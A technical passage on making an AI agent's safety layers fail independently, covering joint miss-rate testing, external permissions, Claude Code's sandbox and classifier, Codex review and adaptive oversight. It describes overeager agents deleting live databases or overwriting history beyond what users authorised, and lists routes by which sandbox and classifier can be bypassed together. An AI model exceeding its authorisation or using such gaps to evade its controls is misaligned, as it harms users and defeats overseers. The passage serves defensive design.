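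In the August 2026 experiment, Bhardwaj and colleagues deliberately varied the amount of sharing. Two agents worked in sequence on 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy. Fixed code checked whether each agent had obeyed its rules. The first agent always used the same small Mistral model, while the second used one of three models.

| Second agent's model | First agent failed | Second agent failed | Both expected to fail if independent | Both failed |
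|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% |
| Different model, same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% |
| Different model, different company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% |

When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Their failures were less correlated when they used different models, but choosing models from different companies didn't consistently reduce the correlation further. Even when the models came from different companies, the agents failed together more than twice as often as they would have if their failures were independent.

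Some of this could have happened because the second agent received the first one's mistakes. But Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same pattern when agents worked separately on the same task, so that can't be the whole explanation. The agents were doing tasks, not judging harmful actions, so the figures are an imperfect guide to the shop's layers. They are still a strong reason not to run the agent, its world model and its harm model on one language model.

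### Certifying a joint miss rate

Bhardwaj and colleagues also showed how to put a guaranteed bound on a combined system's reliability without assuming independence. The simplest method ignores the separate rates and calculates the bound from tests of the whole system together. With 40 joint misses in 1,000 representative trials, the shop could say with 95% confidence that the joint rate is below about 5.2%.

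If the shop had several layers and had tested them only in smaller groups, never all together, it could calculate the worst overall result consistent with those measurements. Bhardwaj and colleagues did this for four agents on 717 tasks. Using results for single agents and pairs, they could guarantee that all four would succeed on at least 24.6% of the tasks. Adding results for groups of three raised that minimum to 41.2%. The actual figure was 53.3%.

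Fitting a standard formula for dependence and using it to fill the gaps can give wrong results even when the formula matches the available data. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated a case in which the formula matched every single and paired result but was wrong about all three components together. A bound that should have been valid 95% of the time was valid in 36% of trials with 250 tasks and in only 1% with 2,000, because more data made the estimate more precise without correcting the formula's error. A team that estimates beta from pairs of layers and uses it to predict how three will behave takes a similar risk.

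Any such guarantee covers only the mix of tasks, the model versions and the arrangement of components in the test. If the shop updates its harm model or moves to new storage, it has to test the layers together again.

### How many actions a test needs

A test with no joint misses doesn't show that the joint miss rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

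p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the exact number of trials without a failure that a tester needs to show that a failure rate is below a given target: 29 for 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. To claim a joint miss rate below 1 in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 trials with no joint misses. With one joint miss, it would need about 47,000 trials in total. Srivastava recommends choosing the target before testing, and the shop should do so to avoid picking one that fits the results.

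Assuming independence would make the test seem to need far fewer actions. With about 300 actions and no misses by either layer, the shop could show that each layer misses fewer than 1 in 100, then multiply the rates to get 1 in 10,000. But multiplying the rates assumes independence, which the test was supposed to check. Without that assumption, the same 300 actions show only that both layers miss the same action less than 1 time in 100.

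The trials also have to be representative and roughly independent. A test of 100 rewordings of each of 300 actions may amount to only 300 useful trials, and a test confined to familiar situations doesn't cover distribution shift. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that passing must reflect a general ability to prevent harm, because a system may have learned only to pass that test.

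A small test that produces no harmful results is still useful for common failures. Kaur considered such a test with 520 prompts. The result cuts the odds that the harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% to about 7% of what they were, but it cuts the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% only to 77%. Joint misses should be rarer than the misses of either layer, so a test large enough for each layer may be far too small for the pair.

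A figure of "0% joint misses" could mean 0 in 30 or, after rounding, 4 in 1,000. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that AI developers count trials in different ways. One result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while others counted tasks on which the model had several attempts, up to 30 in some cases. The shop should publish the number of joint misses, the number of distinct actions, how it chose those actions, how many attempts each one had, and whether it counted "review" as a stop.

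## Reducing the causes that the layers share

If testing shows too many joint misses, making each layer more accurate may barely help, because the remaining misses tend to be shared. The online shop will usually do better by changing what the layers depend on. Moving the impact limit outside the agent removes the most dependence between the layers. Giving the layers separate evidence and models, using uncertain beliefs more cautiously, and adding feedback from past mistakes each remove less.

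### Six types of diversity

The NRC distinguishes six types of *diversity*, or ways two systems can differ, for reactor protection systems. McDermid and colleagues asked whether ideas from this kind of engineering could help assess the strength of AI guardrails. The NRC's types make a useful checklist for the server agent's two layers.

| Type | Question | Usual answer for the server agent |
|---|---|---|
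| Function | Do the layers look for different things? | Yes, one looks for large changes and the other for harm |
| Design | Do they reach verdicts by different methods? | Usually, unless safety critics supply the limit's scores |
| Signal | Do they act on different information? | Often not, because both use the agent's notes or forecasts |
| Software | Do they run different programs or networks? | Partly, since one language model may serve both |
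| Equipment | Do they run on different machines? | Often not, so an agent with administrator powers might stop both |
| People | Did different people specify and train them? | Often not in a small company |

The usual argument for combining an impact limit with a harm model is that they have different functions, but this difference gives little protection if both layers act on the same signal. Nuclear plants avoid this problem by basing protection on separate physical measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow.

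*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reports that the diverse parts of Airbus flight controls had apparently never had a critical failure, despite enormous use. But in 2008 an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because of a poor algorithm for cleaning up sensor data, and that algorithm had no diverse backup. The server agent's equivalent of that algorithm is the step that turns command output into a belief about which machine is live.

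### Enforcing the limit outside the agent

Permissions, quotas, delayed deletion and undo don't depend on the agent's predictions. They can also be simple enough for staff to check completely, which allows a much stronger argument about joint misses.

Littlewood and Rushby developed that argument after one of them helped with the difficult assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its reactor has two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly call that much code flawless, so the system was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so its engineers might reasonably claim that its design has no faults.

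For the shop, let the harm model be the complex layer and a deletion permission the simple one. Littlewood and Rushby's result is then

P(both miss) ≤ p_A × p_B

where p_A is the harm model's miss rate and p_B is the probability that the permission is *imperfect*, meaning that at least one action it should stop would get past it.

The product is valid because p_B is the probability that the permission has a flaw, not the rate at which it misses harmful actions. Miss rates are linked because an action that the harm model misses is more likely to be a hard one, which a second layer is also more likely to miss. But whether the permission has a flaw depends on how staff set it up, not on how hard any one action is. Littlewood and Rushby also make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect second layer fails whenever the first does.

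Suppose the harm model misses 10% of large harmful actions and there is a 1% chance that the permission has a flaw. The joint miss rate is then at most 0.1%. The result is even more useful against an agent that tries many plans, because a flawless permission blocks every large harmful action. The chance that at least one gets through therefore stays at or below 1%, however many plans the agent tries. If each plan instead had a separate 0.1% chance of passing, that chance would reach 63% after 1,000 plans.

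Both figures leave out mistakes that affect the two layers together, such as protecting the wrong machine because the inventory is out of date. Littlewood and Rushby represent these with a probability C that both layers are certain to fail:

P(both miss) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

If there is a 1% chance that the inventory is wrong in this way, the bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, and nearly all of that bound comes from the inventory. Littlewood and Rushby suggested a C of 1 in 100,000 for a safety-critical system whose channels share almost nothing. A shop that last checked its inventory a year ago couldn't justify a figure close to that.

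The shop also has to support its value for p_B. Littlewood and Rushby accept evidence such as a precise statement of what the layer must prevent, a proof that it does so, and tests with no failures. A single failure in testing disproves the claim of perfection. Even a simple control can easily be flawed. PocketOS, for example, wrongly believed that its access token covered only web domains. The shop should therefore try every route to deletion from the agent's own account, not only read the settings.

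A good target for such a check is a property like "no command from the agent's account can make an order backup unrecoverable within seven days". Delayed deletion can provide this without any judgment about which deletions are harmful, though it requires a week of extra storage. It doesn't prevent leaks, and it protects backups only if somebody notices the loss in time.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) can't replace the permission in this argument. For a server agent, it depends on learned forecasts and learned values, which nobody can check for every command. It almost certainly misses some harmful action, so p_B is close to 1 and the bound is about the same as the harm model's own miss rate. AUP might still catch many of the harm model's misses, but the shop would have to measure how many. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood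 and colleagues relaxed perfection to "quasi-perfection", meaning an extremely small failure rate, but AUP's failure rate is far too high to qualify.

Building a check from rules doesn't by itself make it fail independently of a learned harm model. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three rule-based checks that intercept an agent's tool calls. The checks rescued 19.9% of the runs that would have failed and wrongly interfered in only 0.5% of cases. But they looked for errors such as missing arguments and skipped steps, not for harm, and they received the agent's current plan as context. If the plan wrongly identifies the live database as the test copy, such a check can allow the deletion because the call is complete and correctly formed.

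### A sandbox and a classifier in one product

Anthropic's Claude Code can combine a learned harm model with an external limit, a *sandbox* that restricts what the agent's commands can do. According to Anthropic's documentation, the operating system enforces the restrictions on each command and on any program the command starts. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, and it needs approval to contact a new internet domain.

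The harm model in auto mode is a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the output of its commands. Anthropic removed these so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Removing them also keeps out a mistaken note such as "this is the test machine". But if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the name or made it up.

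Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few actions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

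The sandbox's limits don't depend on consent, so it can stop some of these actions. If a command tries to delete files outside the permitted folders, the operating system blocks the deletion, even if the user seemed to have approved it. But the sandbox doesn't protect against harmful requests to a permitted domain. If the server agent needs access to its cloud provider's domain for ordinary work, a command to delete a storage volume there can get through.

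The two layers therefore depend on very different things, and Anthropic recommends adding isolation to the classifier when the agent runs unattended. Several details of the product can still make them fail together:

- **The retry.** When the sandbox blocks a command, the agent may try it again outside. In auto mode the classifier decides whether to allow this, so one mistake by the classifier can defeat both layers.
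- **Permission rules.** If a user's rule already allows the command, it can run outside the sandbox without the classifier checking it either.
- **File edits.** The agent's built-in editing tools run outside the sandbox, and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier. Anthropic's reason is that people can review such edits through version control, but that doesn't help with a file nobody has committed.
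- **Start-up failures.** The sandbox is off by default. If a user turns it on and it can't start, commands run without it unless the user has changed another setting.
- **The fallback model.** According to Anthropic, the classifier normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5. If that model is unavailable, the classifier may use the same model as the agent.

A strict setting removes the retry, and another setting makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start. Users must also choose the mode in which sandboxed commands still go through the normal permission checks. In the other mode, running in the sandbox can be enough to get a command approved, so some commands never reach the classifier.

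OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar pairing in Codex, the company's programming agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, and a separate reviewer agent judges requests to cross the boundary. The reviewer handles only those requests, so actions inside the sandbox get no second check. Once the reviewer approves a request, the sandbox no longer blocks that action. The shop needs both layers to check the same action to get the benefit of having two.

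Human approval added little as a second layer in a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, even though a person differs from a classifier in nearly every respect on the NRC's list. Each of 1,053 paid testers received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, while the classifier blocked 937. The testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

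Both would therefore have missed the same 110 commands, compared with about 100 if their failures were independent. Adding a person would have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110. The main problem was that people missed so much. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That review is more likely to work if staff receive a few such requests a week rather than dozens a day.

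### Separate evidence, world models and base models

Simple external controls cannot prevent some harmful actions. For example, the server agent may need permission to change order records, and no quota can distinguish a correct change from a wrong one. For these actions, the shop can reduce what the two layers have in common.

The easiest useful change is often to give one layer its own evidence. Before a deletion, the harm model could query the cloud provider's records directly to find which environments use the database. A similar lookup before the PocketOS deletion could have contradicted the agent's guess that only the staging environment was at risk. Both layers would still fail if the provider's record were wrong, but they would no longer depend on the agent's reading of it.

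Anthropic made a change of this kind to its classifier after the safety company Apollo Research had attacked it with synthetic cases. The classifier now receives facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains uncommitted work. This change and new rules on handling data cut the miss rate on Apollo's attacks from 12% to 7%. However, the updated classifier missed about 2% of the attacks that the earlier version had caught, so the shop should retest old cases after adding a signal.

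Giving each layer its own world model costs more, because the shop has to train or rent a second model and run it for every action. It protects against forecasting errors that only one model makes, but not against errors caused by a concept that both models lack, such as a file being the only copy. Separate training data would help with those only if it recorded the missing fact. The shop could also have one group of people label the harm model's examples and another choose the impact limit's auxiliary goals.

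Changing only the base model seems to do the least to reduce the causes that the layers share. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, was an early test of this idea. It combined reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, into ensembles. The members of some ensembles started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, while the members of others also had different seeds for pretraining, the first stage of training on general text.

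Both kinds of reward model ensemble worked better than a single reward model, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed. Neither kind stopped the language model from exploiting errors that every member shared. On a task that rewarded helpful answers, for instance, the trained model increasingly wrote lists because all the reward models gave lists high scores.

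Those models were small by current standards and learned from the same data, but the later studies of language models from different companies also found many shared errors. The errors of Yang's hand-written rules overlapped much less with those of language-model judges, at least on mostly familiar actions. If the shop can make only one change, adding a different kind of check or a new source of evidence looks better than adding a second vendor's model.

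### Judging by the worst plausible state

The shop can also change how a layer uses an uncertain belief. A more cautious rule than averaging is

score = the highest score in any state with a probability of at least τ

where τ is the lowest probability that the shop treats as plausible.

In the earlier example, the agent was 98% confident that a live database was a test copy, and both layers allowed its deletion because they averaged over both possibilities. With τ at 1%, the 2% chance that the database is live counts as plausible, so the impact and harm scores rise to 1 and 0.9, far above the caps, and both layers block the deletion. The shop could prevent the deletion by changing only one layer, since either can stop an action.

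The Bayesian guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 works in a similar way for harm. For impact, the rule would use the worst plausible change instead of the averages in Nayebi's belief-based penalty, which compares the average state before an action with the average state after it. Opposite changes can cancel out in that comparison. Suppose the agent can't tell which of two equally likely servers it is using, and a command would restore the order history on one but destroy it on the other. The average chance of having the history is 50% before and after the command, so the penalty is zero, even though the worst plausible change is losing the whole history.

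This caution causes false alarms. Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 deletions and its probability estimates are accurate. It puts the chance that the database is live at 0.1% in 9,000 cases, 2% in 900 cases and 50% in 100 cases. The three groups would then contain 9, 18 and 50 live databases.

| Rule | Live databases deleted | Harmless deletions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Average over states | 27 | 50 |
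| Worst state with a probability of at least 1% | 9 | 932 |
| Worst state with a probability of at least 0.05% | 0 | 9,923 |

The 1% rule saves another 18 databases but blocks another 882 harmless deletions. The strictest rule prevents every loss by preventing all the work.

Anthropic's classifier shows this trade-off. Its fast first stage, which is instructed to err towards blocking, missed 6.6% of the 52 overeager actions and flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first stage flagged. With both stages, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of the overeager ones.

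The second stage reads the same information as the first, so it can clear a dangerous action by reasoning badly about it. The shop could instead gather new evidence after each block by looking up the provider's records. Under the 1% rule, the layers would block 1,000 of the 10,000 deletions. If the records are accurate, the 932 harmless deletions would go ahead after a short delay and the 68 live databases would stay safe.

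The rule still depends on the agent's beliefs, so it helps only when the agent has some doubt. It does not correct errors the agent is confident about or supply concepts the agent lacks.

### Adjusting caution after each outcome

The last option uses what happens after an action as another signal. Overman and Bayati call their version Calibrated Collective Oversight. It uses their AUP-like penalty, in which several scorers, called *overseers*, compare each proposed action with a cautious baseline action:

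penalty = Σ |overseer's score for the action − overseer's score for the baseline|

The agent then chooses the action with the highest value of

task value − λ × penalty

where λ sets how cautious it is. After every step, the method changes λ according to the harm that occurred:

new λ = old λ + η × (observed harm − α)

Here α is the average harm that the shop will accept and η is the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.1, one fully harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 harmless actions to offset one fully harmful action.

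Overman and Bayati proved that the average harm over the first n steps is at most

α + ((λ_max − λ_start) / η + 1) / n

where λ_max is the level of caution at which the agent always chooses the baseline. If λ_max is 1 and λ starts at 0, the bound is 16% after 100 steps and 6% after 1,100. It holds however the situations change, even if an adversary chooses them. But it requires a baseline that never causes harm, overseers that give every other action a penalty above zero, and an accurate report of the harm after each step.

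Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for unethical acts such as stealing and betrayal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played one game, *Hero of Kendrickstone*, while five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw it, each responsible for one ethical concern, such as honesty or fairness. Only avoidable violations counted as harm. The results below are averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

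| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the baseline | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The method kept violations close to each target. The 15% target cut them by about two-fifths with no visible loss of reward, while the 5% target reduced reward by about a quarter. However, separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 also counted the violations, and those counts determined the baseline and the adjustments to λ. A violation that Sonnet missed could therefore have been absent from the results.

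A blind spot shared by the overseers is harder to overcome. Overman and Bayati showed that the agent avoids every harmful action once

λ ≥ B / κ

where B is the largest advantage in task value that any action has over the baseline, and κ is the smallest penalty that the overseers give any harmful action. Suppose B is 5. If κ is 10, a λ of 0.5 is enough. If the overseers barely distinguish one harmful action from doing nothing, so that κ is 0.01, the required λ could be as high as 500. A harmless action with a penalty of 1 would then lose 500 points, and the agent would do almost no work.

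If every overseer mistakes the live database for a test copy and scores its deletion the same as doing nothing, the penalty is zero whatever the value of λ, so it cannot stop the deletion. Adding overseers that make the same mistake leaves the penalty at zero. The feedback also fails if the judge that reports harm makes this mistake, because it then reports no harm and the method lowers λ after the loss.

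Even with honest feedback, the method can respond only after harm has been observed. That is acceptable for frequent, repairable mistakes, such as restarting the wrong program or sending a customer the wrong template, but much less so for deleting the order database. With α at 0.01 and η at 0.1, 1,000 uneventful commands lower λ by 1, so the agent becomes less cautious during a long quiet period before its first disaster. Overman and Bayati themselves consider the method poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend separate monitoring of individual actions for those.

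### Choosing what to change

For each entry on its list of large harmful actions, the shop can work through these steps:

1. **Look for an external control.** If a permission, quota, delay or backup can prevent or undo the harm without a forecast, put it in place first. Test it with the agent's own account.
2. **Close the exceptions.** Make sure that neither the agent nor the harm model can waive the control, and that a single settings rule can't exempt an action from both layers.
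3. **Add a separate signal.** If no simple control exists, give one layer evidence that doesn't pass through the agent. Consider a second world model or base model only after that.
4. **Decide what to do about doubt.** If the agent's beliefs usually show some uncertainty when it is wrong, judge irreversible actions by the worst plausible state. Choose τ according to how many extra lookups the shop can handle.
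5. **Use feedback for common harms.** Let outcomes adjust the agent's caution on mistakes that are frequent, visible and repairable. Don't let a quiet period loosen the limits on irreversible actions.
6. **Repeat the joint test.** If joint misses haven't fallen, return to the dependency map and look for another shared cause. If they remain too frequent, take away the agent's power to perform that action and give the job to a person.
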